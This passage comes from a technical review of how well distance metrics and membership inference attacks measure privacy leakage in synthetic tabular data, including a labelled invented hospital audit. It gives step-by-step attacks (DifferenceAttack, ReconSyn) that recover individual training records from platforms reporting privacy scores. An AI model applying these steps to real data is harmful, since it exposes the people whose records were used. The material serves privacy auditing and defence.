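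A publisher could easily add a check for unique values, but the check would still miss rare combinations of common values, which extended-TAPAS can detect. A fixed distance weights every column equally before anyone knows where the leak is.

### How DCR moved as the risk changed

A check that misses individual leaks could still be useful if it rose and fell with the overall risk. Zamanlooy and colleagues tested whether DCR does this by changing one training or generation setting at a time in ClavaDDPM and TabDiff, using the Czech bank transactions and the hospital records of people with diabetes. They measured risk as the share of members that the Tartan Federer attack caught at an FPR of 10%, and DCR as the share of synthetic rows closer to the training data than to holdout data.

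| Change | Attack success | DCR for ClavaDDPM | DCR for TabDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training steps | Rose | Rose, but understated the increase for the white-box attack | Stayed near ideal |
| More training rows | Fell sharply | Moved towards ideal | Stayed near ideal |
| Larger model | Rose | Followed on hospital data, not on bank data | Barely moved |
| More synthetic rows | Rose (black-box attack) | Failed to follow | Failed to follow |
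| More diffusion steps | Rose, more for ClavaDDPM | Rose and then fell on bank data | Stayed near ideal on hospital data |

A data holder who monitored DCR while adding training steps or training rows would have drawn roughly the right conclusions about ClavaDDPM. With TabDiff, DCR stayed almost ideal throughout, while the attack's success changed dramatically. The DCR results alone would not have shown the data holder which model they were reliable for.

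On the bank data, DCR did not track ClavaDDPM's size, possibly because the table has many training rows and only eight columns. Zamanlooy and colleagues suggest that this kept the synthetic rows from collapsing onto training rows, even though the model leaked in other ways.

The expected share of synthetic rows closer to the training data does not change with the number of rows generated, even though an attacker learns more from a larger table. Suppose that a generator produces a near copy of one patient once in every 50,000 rows on average. A table of 20,000 rows then has about a 33% chance of containing such a copy, and a table of 200,000 rows has about a 98% chance. In the experiments, the increase in risk was especially large for ClavaDDPM models trained on small datasets when they generated ten times as many rows as they had been trained on.

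Batch size, the number of records the model processes in one training step, had no consistent effect. Larger batches made ClavaDDPM easier to attack with Tartan Federer but generally made TabDiff harder to attack. Zamanlooy and colleagues could not explain the difference. For ClavaDDPM, DCR stayed flat on the bank data while the risk rose. On the hospital data, DCR tracked the black-box attack's success but did not reflect an early jump in the white-box attack's success.

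On the bank data, the attack on TabDiff kept getting stronger between 20,000 and 100,000 training steps, while most quality measures changed little. For example, the average error in the proportions of each category fell only from 0.007 to 0.006. More training data reduced the risk substantially, though it did not improve every measure of quality.

The alternatives to DCR were no more reliable. For ClavaDDPM, the researchers calculated NNDR, a "hitting rate" that counts real rows with a near match in the synthetic table, and a measure that gives extra weight to columns with rare values. The hitting rate sometimes indicated high risk when even the white-box attack found none. NNDR did not reflect several changes that affected the attacks, and the weighted measure sometimes followed a completely different pattern.

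DCR agreed more closely with attack results when Zamanlooy and colleagues switched to the Ensemble attack from the MIDST challenge, which combines DOMIAS, RMIA and distances. The attack uses distances itself, so some agreement is expected. Its success still rose with model size on the bank data and with the number of synthetic rows, and DCR did not reflect these increases.

### When the published scores leak

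The checks can also leak information themselves. Ganev and De Cristofaro studied platforms that let a customer generate synthetic tables, edit them and request privacy scores for the edited versions. These platforms compute each score by comparing the edited table with the real training data and add no noise, so a customer can use the scores to get information about one person at a time.

Their DifferenceAttack needs only two requests:

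1. The attacker generates a synthetic table and requests its number of exact matches with the training data.
2. The attacker adds the target record to the table and requests the number again.

If the match count rises from three to four, the training data included the target's record or an identical one from somebody else. If the count stays at three, the target was not in the training data. On one unusual record from a six-column version of Adult, this attack had an AUC of 1.00 against all five generators and took less than a second. DOMIAS and two shadow-model attacks had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.95 and took between one and 124 hours. An attacker who knows all but one of a training record's values can find the missing one in the same way, by trying every possible value until the match count rises.

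The second attack, ReconSyn, recovers complete records without knowing a target in advance. It works as follows:

1. The attacker generates a large synthetic sample, groups it into clusters and picks the smallest ones, where unusual people are likely to be.
2. The attacker generates more tables and tests the rows that fall in those clusters. To find the distance of a single row, the attacker submits it with 100 copies of a common row whose distance is already known. If that distance is 2 and the platform reports an average of 200/101, or 1.98, the tested row must be at distance zero, so it is an exact copy of a training record.
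3. For rows that are close but not exact, the attacker changes one column at a time and keeps the changes that reduce the distance, until it reaches zero.

ReconSyn recovered between 78% and 100% of the outliers in the training data, depending on the dataset and generator. Training the generator with differential privacy did not help. On the six-column Adult data, the attack still recovered more than 95% of the outliers at ε = 0.1, because the scores gave access to the raw training data regardless of how the generator was trained. The attack recovered about 79% of all training records even when the "generator" picked values at random.

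Filters that delete synthetic rows too close to real ones can also reveal the real ones. If a platform generates enough rows and always removes those near training records, an attacker can locate the records from the gaps that remain. Ganev and De Cristofaro recovered all the outliers this way in data with two columns and 84% with three. With four columns, they recovered only 1% because there were too many possible gaps to search within 12 hours. An attacker targeting one known person can search around that person's record alone, which remains feasible with over 100 columns if the platform lets customers fix some of the values.

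The attacks require repeated access to the scores, so they don't show that a hospital endangers its patients by calculating DCR privately and publishing a single table. ReconSyn used up to 1,000 rounds of generated tables on most datasets and 5,000 on one. When Ganev and De Cristofaro allowed only one request, it recovered 8% to 17% of the outliers in the six-column data and none in the larger datasets. At least two thirds of its guesses on the six-column data were wrong. Data holders should therefore keep detailed scores away from outsiders, or at least not let them request scores for tables of their own.

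### Separating the distance from the summary

Ganev and De Cristofaro also built tables that pass all three tests while obviously violating privacy. One was an exact copy of the holdout data, whose records also belong to real people. It passed because the tests check only for closeness to the training data. Another contained almost exact copies of every outlier in the training data, plus thousands of copies of one point in the middle. The outliers made up only about 2% of that table, so they couldn't determine its 5th percentile.

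The tests also reject safe data. Ganev and De Cristofaro drew 1,000 fresh datasets from the true distribution, without using the training data, and only 274 passed all three tests. The DCR test alone passed 48% of the datasets, about as expected, because it compares two random samples and either is about equally likely to have the larger percentile. A publisher with a perfect generator could keep generating tables until one passed, which would take fewer than four attempts on average. Allowing a margin for random variation would fix this fault but would also let more real leaks through.

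Most of these failures come from reducing the distances to one number. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 training patients and 1,000 holdout patients, and its generator produces 1,000 synthetic ones. Twenty of these are near copies of 20 different training patients, and the other 980 are equally likely to be closer to either group. The expected share closer to the training data is (20 + 490)/1,000, or 51%, compared with 50% if there were no copies. Random variation can easily move the share by more than one percentage point, so the share would not reveal the copies.

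An attack based on the same kind of distance can identify all 20 patients. It measures the distance from every real patient to the nearest synthetic one and flags those with a distance close to zero. If no holdout patient has such a close match, it identifies 2% of members without a false positive. The auditor has to report that figure because the attack's AUC could also be only 0.51, barely above chance.

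Some researchers have therefore kept the distance measure but changed how they summarize it. Wang and colleagues measure the distance from each real record to its closest synthetic record, then divide a chosen percentile of the training distances by the same percentile of the holdout distances. In the hospital example, this ratio would be close to zero at the 1st percentile, since the closest 2% of training patients have near copies. It would be much less alarming at the 5th percentile, so a publisher needs to check several percentiles. *ReMIA* (2026) also starts from the real records, but counts how many training records are closer to the synthetic data than to the holdout data, which again produces an average.

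*Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) counts the synthetic rows whose distance to the closest real record is below a low percentile of the distances between real records, then divides that count by the number expected. This at least shows how many rows are suspiciously close, which a pass-fail result does not.

Used in these ways, distances are useful for catching gross copying, such as a table made up mostly of slightly altered real rows. In the intensive care data, the gap between holdout and training distances was largest for the generator that was also easiest to attack. The plain nearest-record attack performed almost as well as the best methods in several of the comparisons described earlier, and on the diabetes records the Ensemble attack worked with distances alone. Steier and colleagues themselves say that distance-based attacks have an advantage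 over DCR and NNDR because they measure the risk directly.

Summarizing the distances differently cannot recover information lost in computing them. The Dutch value counts as one column in 15 whether the publisher takes a mean, a percentile or a separate score for each person. Mendelevitch and Lesh weight all columns equally, though they mention that some could be given more weight. Weighting by rarity would help with this record, but a publisher who chose the weights in advance would have to guess which columns, or combinations of columns, the generator would expose.

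## How far the results of an attack can be trusted

A high attack score may come from a flaw in the test rather than a leak, though a careful auditor can rule out most such flaws. A low score may only mean that the attack was weak, and nobody can rule out that a better attack would succeed.

An attack's result is a lower bound on what the strongest attacker with the same access could achieve. Suppose the best possible attack on a synthetic table would catch 60% of members at an FPR of 10%. If one auditor's attack catches 14% at the same FPR and another's catches 35%, both results are valid lower bounds, but both underestimate the risk. An outsider with worse reference data or less skill may achieve less than the auditor.

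### Why one low score proves little

In their study of combined attacks, Ward and colleagues measured how much the choice of attack matters. They trained each of nine generators five times on each of 57 public datasets and ran eight attacks on the resulting 2,565 synthetic tables. The attacks used only the synthetic data and, in some cases, reference data. The Data Plagiarism Index was the strongest attack more often than any other, but someone who ran it alone would have missed the strongest attack about five times out of six.

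The attacks also disagreed about individuals. When the researchers flagged the higher-scoring half of the records under each attack on data from TabSyn, many pairs of attacks disagreed on 20% to 40% of the records. Two unrelated attacks would disagree on 50%. A person may therefore look safe under one attack and exposed under another.

Ward and colleagues then combined all eight attacks in three ways. The first averages the scores, the second gives more weight to attacks that had performed best more often, and the third flags a record if more than half of the attacks flag it. The table compares these combinations with three of the single attacks. Ranks run from 1 (best) to 11.

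| Attack | Mean rank by AUC | Among the best three | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 3.7 | 44.7% | 6.6% |
| Majority vote | 3.7 | 43.6% | 9.4% |
| Plain average | 4.3 | 37.8% | 6.1% |
| Data Plagiarism Index | 5.5 | 31.4% | 10.8% |
| Nearest synthetic record | 5.7 | 31.7% | 12.0% |
| Nearest record, calibrated | 7.8 | 20.8% | 11.1% |

The combined attacks seldom came first or did badly. A randomly chosen combination had a higher AUC than a randomly chosen single attack on 90.6% of the tables. The weighted average had an advantage because its weights came from the same benchmark that tested it, but the majority vote did equally well without weights. Ranks don't show how much more leakage the combinations found, and a better rank may mean very little where all the AUCs are close together.

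When attacks were combined, their variety mattered more than the strength of each one. The plain nearest-record attack contributed more to the combinations than the Data Plagiarism Index did, although the index had the better average rank. Combinations improved once they included about seven attacks and stopped improving at around 11, when most additions were new versions of attacks already included.

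These results are mainly useful to an attacker, who has to pick a method without knowing the true members. An auditor knows the members and can run every attack. This is worthwhile because even the calibrated nearest-record attack, which had the worst average rank of all 11, was the best on one table in nine.

### Reporting the worst of many attacks

*Synth-MIA*, a software library by Ward and colleagues, runs up to 13 attacks on a synthetic table and reports the highest score. The researchers argue that this gives an exact limit on what an attacker could achieve using only those attacks. Assuming that attackers are restricted in this way is a strong assumption, because the library contains no white-box attacks and no shadow-model attacks that use knowledge of the generator, and attackers may develop new attacks.

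Picking the highest score can also overstate leakage, because even if all 13 attacks are useless, the luckiest will score above 0.5 by chance. In the *Synth-MIA* benchmark, a table of 1,000 rows provided 800 members and only 100 non-members for testing. If the attacks were independent and had no ability to identify members, the highest AUC would still average about 0.55, and the highest share of members apparently identified without a false positive would be about 3%.

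The benchmark's actual averages for CTGAN were 0.544 and 2.8%. Larger tables provided up to 1,000 non-members, which lowers the chance figures to about 0.52 and 0.3%. Overlap between the attacks lowers the chance figures further, but the researchers tried some attacks with several settings, which raises them again. Part of the apparent leakage is therefore probably noise. The evidence is too weak to support Ward and colleagues' conclusion that every type of generator makes 2% to 5% of its training records perfectly detectable. The figures for RealTabFormer, 0.594 and 5.3%, are more likely to reflect real leakage.

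Comparisons between generators are safer, because every generator went through the same procedure. The generators that produced the best data, TabSyn and RealTabFormer, also had the highest average attack scores, as in the group's earlier benchmark. This doesn't show that every improvement in quality reduces privacy, because the generators differ in many other ways. Leakage also tended to be higher when training sets were smaller (a correlation of −0.24), and training on fewer records doesn't improve quality.

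In the benchmark, the highest AUC also had a correlation of only 0.225 with the most common similarity metric, the share of synthetic rows closer to the training data than to other real data. The metric therefore accounted for only about 5% of the variation in attack success. The AUC scores are partly noise, which would keep even a good metric from correlating strongly with them, so this result alone does not show that the metric is poor. The tables that passed distance checks while exposing specific people are stronger evidence against it.

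### Foundation models, and averages that hide people

Some newer generators need no training on the real table. The user copies real rows into the prompt of a foundation model, which its developer has already trained on other data, and asks for more rows like them. The members are the rows in the prompt. Byun and colleagues tested this approach with the language models GPT-4o-mini and LLaMA 3.3 70B, both released in 2024, and with TabPFN v2, which its developers trained on millions of artificial tables. They used 35 public datasets and gave each model 32, 64 or 128 real rows.

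The table shows the average result of the most successful attack on each generator. SMOTE is an old method that, like Mixup, blends pairs of real rows.

| Generator | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| SMOTE | 0.831 | 43.8% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 0.667 | 18.1% |
| TVAE | 0.627 | 6.1% |
| TabPFN v2 | 0.620 | 6.0% |
| TabDiff | 0.600 | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.587 | 5.4% |
| CTGAN | 0.580 | 4.2% |

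Byun and colleagues conclude that foundation models are among the riskier generators, but only LLaMA clearly stands out. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini had a lower AUC than attacks on TVAE and TabDiff, which are not foundation models. The TPR for LLaMA also varied widely between tables, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. The paper's headline gap of 54 percentage points is a maximum, and the average gap between LLaMA and CTGAN was 14.

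The low scores in this table need the same caution as those in *Synth-MIA*, because each is also the highest from 13 attacks, and the training sets were tiny. If 13 independent attacks guessed at random, the best would have an average AUC of about 0.59 with 32 members and 0.54 with 128. Chance could therefore explain much of the fall in TVAE's AUC between these sizes, described earlier, and of the similar fall for GPT-4o-mini, from 0.617 to 0.563.

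On the four tables where leakage was greatest, the researchers also examined LLaMA's rare rows separately. They counted a value as rare if at most 5% of rows shared it or, for numbers, fell in the same one of 20 equal intervals. The highest AUC was 0.814 for all rows and 0.979 for the rare ones. A data holder who saw only the first figure would not know that an attacker could identify the most unusual people almost perfectly.

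An average over all rows can also hide an improvement. Byun and colleagues lowered a language model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 1 to 0.1. The AUC for all rows fell only from 0.814 to 0.811, but the AUC for rare rows fell to 0.842. Giving the model ten rows at a time reduced the AUC to 0.702 for all rows and 0.740 for rare rows. That protection came mostly from leaving unusual values out of the synthetic data, and the similarity of the correlations between columns fell from 0.232 to 0.036.

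The exact figures for rare rows are uncertain because the small training sets contain few of them. Every change the researchers tried lowered the AUC for rare rows from its original 0.979, including one that raised the AUC for all rows to 0.878, so the original figure may have been partly luck.

### How much the attacker has to know

Data holders sometimes dismiss a high attack score, arguing that no outsider would have the auditor's computing power, reference data or knowledge of the generator. Zamanlooy and colleagues tested this objection by removing these advantages one at a time. They attacked ClavaDDPM, using the same bank and hospital data and measure of success as in their tests of DCR.

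The success of the Tartan Federer attack depended little on computing power. The attack normally used 20 shadow models for the bank data and seven for the hospital data, but with only one, its white-box success fell by less than three percentage points on both datasets. That drop is not much larger than the sampling error, since a TPR of 40% measured on the 1,000 members in the bank tests has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

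The next table shows what happened when the attacker's shadow models or data differed from the target's.

| Difference from the target | Tartan Federer | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Longer training | Little change | Little change |
| Larger network | Little change | Little change |
| Fewer diffusion steps | Clearly weaker if far fewer | Little change |
| Transactions from other bank accounts | Little change | Little change |
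| Transactions from a later period | Little change | Weaker |
| Each column shuffled separately | White-box version slightly weaker | Little change on bank data |
| Values replaced at random | White-box version slightly weaker | Weaker |

Shuffling keeps the distribution of each column but destroys every relation between columns. The Tartan Federer attack still worked after shuffling, probably because its neural network learns what the loss on a memorised row looks like, and this depends more on the diffusion model than on the data. The Ensemble attack compares densities and distances directly, which would explain why it depends more on realistic data.

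The Tartan Federer attack was sensitive to two differences between the shadow models and the target. When the shadow models used a smaller network than the target, the attack still worked on the bank data but collapsed on the hospital data. It was also clearly weaker when the shadow models trained for only 5,000 steps, compared with 200,000 for the target. An attacker who is unsure of the target's settings should therefore use a large network for the shadow models and train them for a long time.

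These results weaken the argument that a publisher can defeat such attacks by keeping the generator's settings secret. They don't show that secrecy is useless, because the attacker knew that the target was a ClavaDDPM model, and the tests covered no other generators. For an auditor, the results mean that a high score from a well-informed attack can indicate a risk outside the laboratory.

### When a high score misleads

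A high score is good evidence of leakage only if the members and non-members come from the same population. The retina images described earlier did not meet this condition, and data from different periods may not meet it either. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the members are texts from before 2017 and the non-members are texts from 2023 onwards. An attacker could tell them apart by the dates they mention.

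To check whether members and non-members differ systematically, an auditor can train a classifier to tell them apart using only their columns, not the synthetic data. The classifier should do no better than guessing on records held back from its training. If it does better, part of the attack's score may have nothing to do with the generator.

Even a fair test can make an attack look more precise than it is. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag non-members who closely resemble a member. Randomly chosen non-members include few of these lookalikes, so the overall FPR can be low while the FPR among lookalikes is high. Rezaei and Liu conclude that attacks can identify groups of similar records that a model has memorised, but can't reliably tell which record in the group was used. For example, if a synthetic cancer table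 leaks that the training data contained a young leukaemia patient from a small district, an attacker might wrongly pick another young leukaemia patient from that district.

Small samples can make an attack's false-positive rate (FPR) look lower than it is. Suppose an attack flags none of 200 non-members. If its true FPR were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is 1.49%. The test therefore can't rule out a true FPR of nearly 1.5% at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the FPR is below 0.1%, an auditor would need to test about 3,000 non-members and find that the attack flags none of them.

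Base rates matter as soon as somebody wants to act on a flag. The odds that a flagged person is a member are

odds after the attack = odds before the attack × TPR / FPR.

For the attack with the best MIDST score, a TPR of 46% at an FPR of 10%, a flag multiplies the odds that a candidate is a member by 4.6. Fewer than one in twenty flags were therefore correct in the earlier example, where 1% of the candidates were members. The table compares this attack with a hypothetical one that catches only 5% of members, but at an FPR of 0.1%.

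| Share of candidates who are members | Correct flags, 46% at 10% FPR | Correct flags, 5% at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 98% |
| 10% | 34% | 85% |
| 1% | 4% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% |

Most tests use equal numbers of members and non-members, as in the first row, which makes flags look far more reliable than they would be for an outsider searching a whole city. But a low base rate doesn't protect everyone. If an insurer already knows that an applicant attended the hospital during the right year, that applicant is much more likely to be a member than someone picked from a telephone directory.

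### Whether an attack can prove that a record was used

Zhang and colleagues argue that an outsider can never use a membership attack to prove that a company trained a model on a particular record. They wrote about large commercial models and copyright lawsuits, but the reasoning also applies to a patient who suspects that a hospital used their record to train a generator.

To prove convincingly that a record was in the training data, an accuser must show that the attack has a low false-positive rate for that record, meaning it would rarely flag the record if the company had trained the model without it. To measure this rate, the accuser would have to retrain the model many times without the record. They can't do this because they don't know the rest of the training data or the exact training procedure, and retraining a large model is too expensive.

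Testing the attack on other known non-members doesn't solve the problem. In an example from the paper, a model not trained on record x has a loss on x of either 0 or 1, with equal probability. Its loss on every other non-member is always 1. An attack that flags any record with a loss below 0.5 never flags the other non-members, so its false positive rate appears to be zero. Yet it would wrongly flag x half of the time.

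Zhang and colleagues accept some kinds of proof. A news publisher could add a random nine-digit number to each article and later rank all billion possible numbers by the model's loss. If the model was not trained on the article, the true number is equally likely to be anywhere in the ranking, so the probability that it is among the 1,000 with the lowest loss is one in a million. The publisher can calculate this without training a model, because it chose the number at random. Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarks, and the extraction of long passages that a model would be very unlikely to produce by chance.

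This objection is much less serious for a data holder. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) distinguishes between owners who attack their own model before release and outsiders who make claims about a model in use. Owners already know which records are members, so they only need to count how often the attack is right, without having to prove anything about a particular record. Zhang and colleagues agree that researchers can estimate the false-positive rate when they control the data and the training.

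Part of the objection still applies to an owner who trains only one generator. Testing that generator on many non-members gives their average false positive rate (FPR), which can differ from the FPR for one unusual person, as it does for record x. To measure one person's risk, the owner has to train generators repeatedly with and without that person's data, as in the shadow-model tests on a fixed dataset.

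### What differential privacy adds

An attack's success gives a lower bound on the risk, while differential privacy gives an upper bound that covers every possible attack. In the definition given earlier, let S be the set of outputs that lead an attacker to answer "member". The probability of S is then the TPR when the record is in the data and the FPR when it is not, which gives

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

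With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, no attack can identify more than 2.7% of members at an FPR of 1%. With ε = 3, the limit is 20%. With ε = 5, the right-hand side is greater than 1, so the inequality no longer limits the TPR. Applying the definition to the answer "non-member" gives a second inequality, which limits the TPR only to 99.3%.

An auditor can also use the inequality in reverse. If an attack catches 46% of members at an FPR of 10% and δ is zero, then e^ε must be at least 4.6, which makes ε at least 1.53. This would disprove a claim that the generator satisfies differential privacy with ε = 1, but it would not show that the generator satisfies it with ε = 1.53. The models in the MIDST challenge were ordinary diffusion models, which have no proven bound on ε.

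A real audit has to allow for sampling error in both the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR). *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN* (Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) describes the usual method, which replaces the measured TPR with the lower end of its confidence interval and the measured FPR with the upper end. With 100 trials of each kind, the 95% intervals put the TPR at no less than 36% and the FPR at no more than 17.6%, and the bound on ε falls from 1.53 to 0.71. The bound is 1.27 with 1,000 trials of each kind and 1.45 with 10,000.

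The intervals are valid only if the trials are independent. Ganev and colleagues meet this condition by training a new generator for each trial, with or without one chosen record. Trials that test many records against the same generator are not independent, so the intervals understate the uncertainty. The number of trials also limits what an audit can detect. Even an attack that made no mistakes in 1,000 trials with the record and 1,000 without it would show only that ε is at least 5.6.

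### Audits that exposed faulty code

Audits of this kind have been very effective at finding software that doesn't deliver the privacy it promises. Ganev and colleagues audited six public implementations of PATE-GAN, the GAN designed for differential privacy, including three by some of its inventors. PATE-GAN is supposed to work as follows:

1. The program divides the real records into separate parts and trains a discriminator, called a teacher, on each part.
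2. The generator network produces synthetic records, and the teachers vote on whether each one is real or fake.
3. The program adds random noise to the vote counts, so that no single teacher, and therefore no single real record, has much influence on the result.
4. Another discriminator, the student, learns from the synthetic records and the noisy votes, and the generator network learns only from the student.

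The student and generator networks never receive a real record, so the noise in step 3 should protect everything that follows. But black-box membership attacks showed that ε was higher than claimed in all six implementations. A review of the code then found 19 privacy violations. Two implementations, including the one released with the original paper, had no teachers, only a single discriminator trained on all the real data, and did not track the privacy loss. Three others miscalculated the privacy loss. Four took information such as each column's minimum and maximum directly from the real data without adding noise.

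Two of these implementations belong to software libraries with more than 4,500 downloads a month each. The faults did not make the data more useful, and none of the six implementations reproduced the usefulness reported in the original paper.

Ganev and colleagues also describe earlier audits. One found several bugs in implementations of PrivBayes, MST and a GAN called DP-WGAN, using white-box attacks tailored to each implementation and records chosen to be as vulnerable as possible. Using such records is fair in an audit of differential privacy because the guarantee is supposed to cover every possible record. Another study found that the way computers round numbers creates vulnerabilities in MST and in AIM, a related generator.

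In *Synth-MIA*, Ward and colleagues attacked PATE-GAN with ε set to 1 and identified an average of 19% of members with no false positives on the ten datasets with the most leakage. They present this as evidence that a differentially private generator can leak even with a cautious privacy setting. But they used Synthcity's implementation, in which an audit by Ganev and colleagues found three privacy violations. With ε = 1, 100 non-members and no false positives, sampling error in the FPR could explain a TPR of about 8%, but probably not 19%. Selecting the best attack and the ten worst datasets exaggerates the figure, but faulty code is a plausible cause of much of it. Either way, the result does not show that correctly implemented differential privacy fails.

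Low attack scores are much less informative about differentially private data, as a study of student health shows. In *Aim High, Stay Private*, Ghasemizade, Dodds and colleagues (2025) used AIM to make synthetic versions of two datasets from a study of about 600 students, one of survey answers and one of measurements from wearable rings. They attacked eight records at ε = 10 by measuring each record's distance to the nearest synthetic record, and the attack did little or no better than guessing. They conclude that ε = 10 effectively prevents membership inference and that ε = 5 is therefore a fairly conservative choice.

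The experiment can't support that conclusion. The researchers chose the eight records because they could match them between the two datasets, not because they were especially likely to leak from the synthetic data. They also ran only one simple attack. The formal guarantee at ε = 10 is extremely weak, so almost all the evidence for the claimed protection is that this attack failed. The choice of ε = 5 has somewhat better support from the mathematics, but not from the eight records. Even at ε = 5, an attack could in principle have a TPR 148 times its FPR.

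## Running an attack-based audit before releasing data

A data holder can test its own generator better than any outsider because it knows which records were used for training and can hold some out. Most of the important decisions come before the first attack.

The following example, including its results, is invented to show how they fit together. A hospital network wants to publish a synthetic table of its cancer patients, made with the diffusion model TabDDPM.

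### Decisions before training

The data holder first chooses the unit whose membership to protect, usually a person. The invented network has records of 14,000 hospital admissions by 10,000 patients, which it combines into one row per patient. If it needed one row per admission, it would have to keep all of a patient's admissions on the same side of every split and combine their scores.

Next, it sets aside holdout data. This has to happen before training, because a record that the generator has used can no longer serve as a non-member. The network splits its patients at random:

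| Patients | Number | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 6,000 | Train the generator; 3,000 of them also serve as members in the tests |
| Reference | 1,000 | Real records that the simulated attacker holds |
| Selection | 1,000 | Non-members for choosing the attack and its threshold |
| Final test | 2,000 | Non-members for measuring the chosen attack |

Choosing an attack and measuring it on the same records would exaggerate leakage. In *An Energy-Driven Framework For Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation*, Massoli and Spagnuolo (2026) audited a generator they had developed at Italy's national statistics institute. One attack had an AUC of 0.548 on one split of the test records, but its average over twenty splits was 0.492. They used separate records to train the attacks, set the thresholds and measure the results. They also removed records that appeared in both the training and holdout data,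 since these are both members and non-members.

An audit needs to simulate the access an attacker will have, which depends on what the data holder releases. The invented network plans to publish 6,000 synthetic rows and name the type of generator, so it simulates a black-box attacker with reference data. If it shared the generator's weights, it would need to run white-box attacks. If it let users generate rows on demand, it would have to give the simulated attacker as many rows as a user could collect.

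The network also sets its decision rule in advance, using limits it chose itself. At an FPR of about 1%, the upper end of the 95% interval for the TPR must be below 5%. For any patient it tests individually, the upper end of the interval for the AUC must be below 0.7.

### Attacks and controls

The audit should use attacks that rely on different signs of membership, because similar attacks tend to miss the same leaks. The network runs the calibrated nearest-record attack, Gen-LRA, DOMIAS with a flow-based density estimator, and an attack based on the average loss on a surrogate diffusion model trained on the synthetic table.

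A low attack score means little unless the same attack can detect a known leak. To test this, the auditor runs a positive control, in which the attack treats real training rows as synthetic output. *CoRTeC*, which presents a way to release tables under differential privacy, built its control table from 900 random training rows plus the rows of 200 members chosen for testing. About 300 of the 3,000 tested members then had an exact copy in the table. Searching for exact matches gave an AUC of only about 0.55, even though one in ten members was fully exposed. An auditor should therefore judge the control by its TPR at a low FPR.

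On a bank marketing dataset with 36,168 training rows, the *CoRTeC* control separated members from non-members only weakly. Random copies from a large training set rarely belong to the people being tested, so it is better to copy tested members' records deliberately. Massoli and Spagnuolo instead used a copy of the training data as the release, and their attacks reached an AUC of 1. This result shows that the code works, but the test is too easy to show whether an attack would detect a small leak. As a negative control, they also trained a classifier on shuffled membership labels, which should do no better than chance unless the test is flawed.

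As a positive control, the invented network picks 100 of the 1,000 members it uses to choose an attack and replaces 100 synthetic rows with copies of their rows. An attack that recognises exact copies should identify at least these 100 members, or 10% of the 1,000.

| Attack (invented results) | TPR at 1% FPR, positive control | TPR at 1% FPR, real synthetic table |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest record, calibrated | 12.2% | 3.1% |
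| Gen-LRA | 11.5% | 3.8% |
| DOMIAS, flow-based | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Loss on a surrogate model | 12.6% | 4.7% |

DOMIAS missed even exact copies, so its low score on the actual synthetic table is not evidence that the table is safe. The network drops DOMIAS and uses the surrogate attack, the strongest of the four, in the final test.

### From the result to the decision

With the threshold already fixed, the surrogate attack flags 90 of the 2,000 members and 18 of the 2,000 non-members in the final test. The TPR is 4.5% (95% interval 3.7% to 5.5%), and the FPR is 0.9% (95% interval 0.6% to 1.4%). The upper end of the TPR interval is above 5%, so the table fails the first rule.

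The network also tests 20 training patients individually. It picks patients who have a value that nobody else has or a high Achilles score, which means that they differ most from their nearest neighbours. It then trains 400 generators, which it uses to test all 20 patients. For each generator, a separate coin toss for each patient decides whether that patient stays in the training data or is replaced by a reference patient, so each patient is in about half of the training sets. The network uses half of the resulting tables to train a matching-count attack on each patient and the other half to test it.

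The AUC is below 0.62 for 17 of the 20 patients, but it is 0.88, with an interval of 0.83 to 0.93, for a 24-year-old with a rare blood disorder. The most informative counts all involve a diagnosis code that no other patient has.

The network does not publish the table. It merges diagnoses shared by fewer than ten patients into broader groups, halves the training time and cuts the release to 3,000 rows. It then draws a new random split and repeats the whole audit, because with the old split it could have kept adjusting the generator until those particular test patients looked safe.

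In the second audit, the best attack flags 52 of 2,000 members, a TPR of 2.6% (interval 2.0% to 3.4%), and 20 of 2,000 non-members, an FPR of 1.0%. The highest individual AUC is 0.61 (interval 0.53 to 0.69). The table passes both rules, so the network publishes it, keeps the weights private and records both audits.

Some risk remains. If an insurer believes there is a 10% chance that an applicant was in the training data, and the attack flags the applicant, that chance rises to 22%. With the first table, it would have risen to 36%.

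The data the network publishes has to come from the generator it audited. If the network retrained on all 10,000 patients after the audit, the holdout patients would be in the training data of a generator that nobody had tested. The network also needs a new audit if it changes the model, its settings or its training data, or releases more rows.

### Cost, and two cheaper methods

Individual tests take most of the computation. If one TabDDPM model trains in six minutes, training 400 takes 40 hours. Pathak and colleagues timed a shadow-model attack on ten records with four generators and four datasets. It took between 4 hours 42 minutes and 20 hours 48 minutes on a machine with 20 processor cores.

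*ReMIA* describes a test that trains only two generators:

1. The data holder draws two random groups of equal size from its records, and may also draw a third group to share between the two generators.
2. It trains one generator on the first group and one on the second, adding the shared group to both, and produces a synthetic table from each.
3. A neural network learns to tell which of the two tables a synthetic row came from. Training continues until the network has nearly memorised the answers, with an AUC of 0.99 on the synthetic rows.
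4. The network then guesses which of the two groups each real record came from. If it beats chance, the synthetic tables contain traces of their own training records.

Each generator trains on half of the data if there is no shared group, and on two thirds if the shared group is as large as each of the other two.

The developers compared this test with shadow-model attacks that each needed 1,200 generators and extra data 20 to 74 times the size of the training set. The new test took less than 24 seconds, not counting the time to train the generators. The table shows AUCs on the Adult data with 1,000 training rows.

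| Generator | ReMIA | Shadow models, typical record | Shadow models, most unusual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayNet | 0.794 | 0.820 | 0.828 |
| Synthpop | 0.674 | 0.669 | 0.790 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 1,000 | 0.607 | 0.660 | 0.803 |
| CTGAN | 0.533 | 0.542 | 0.592 |

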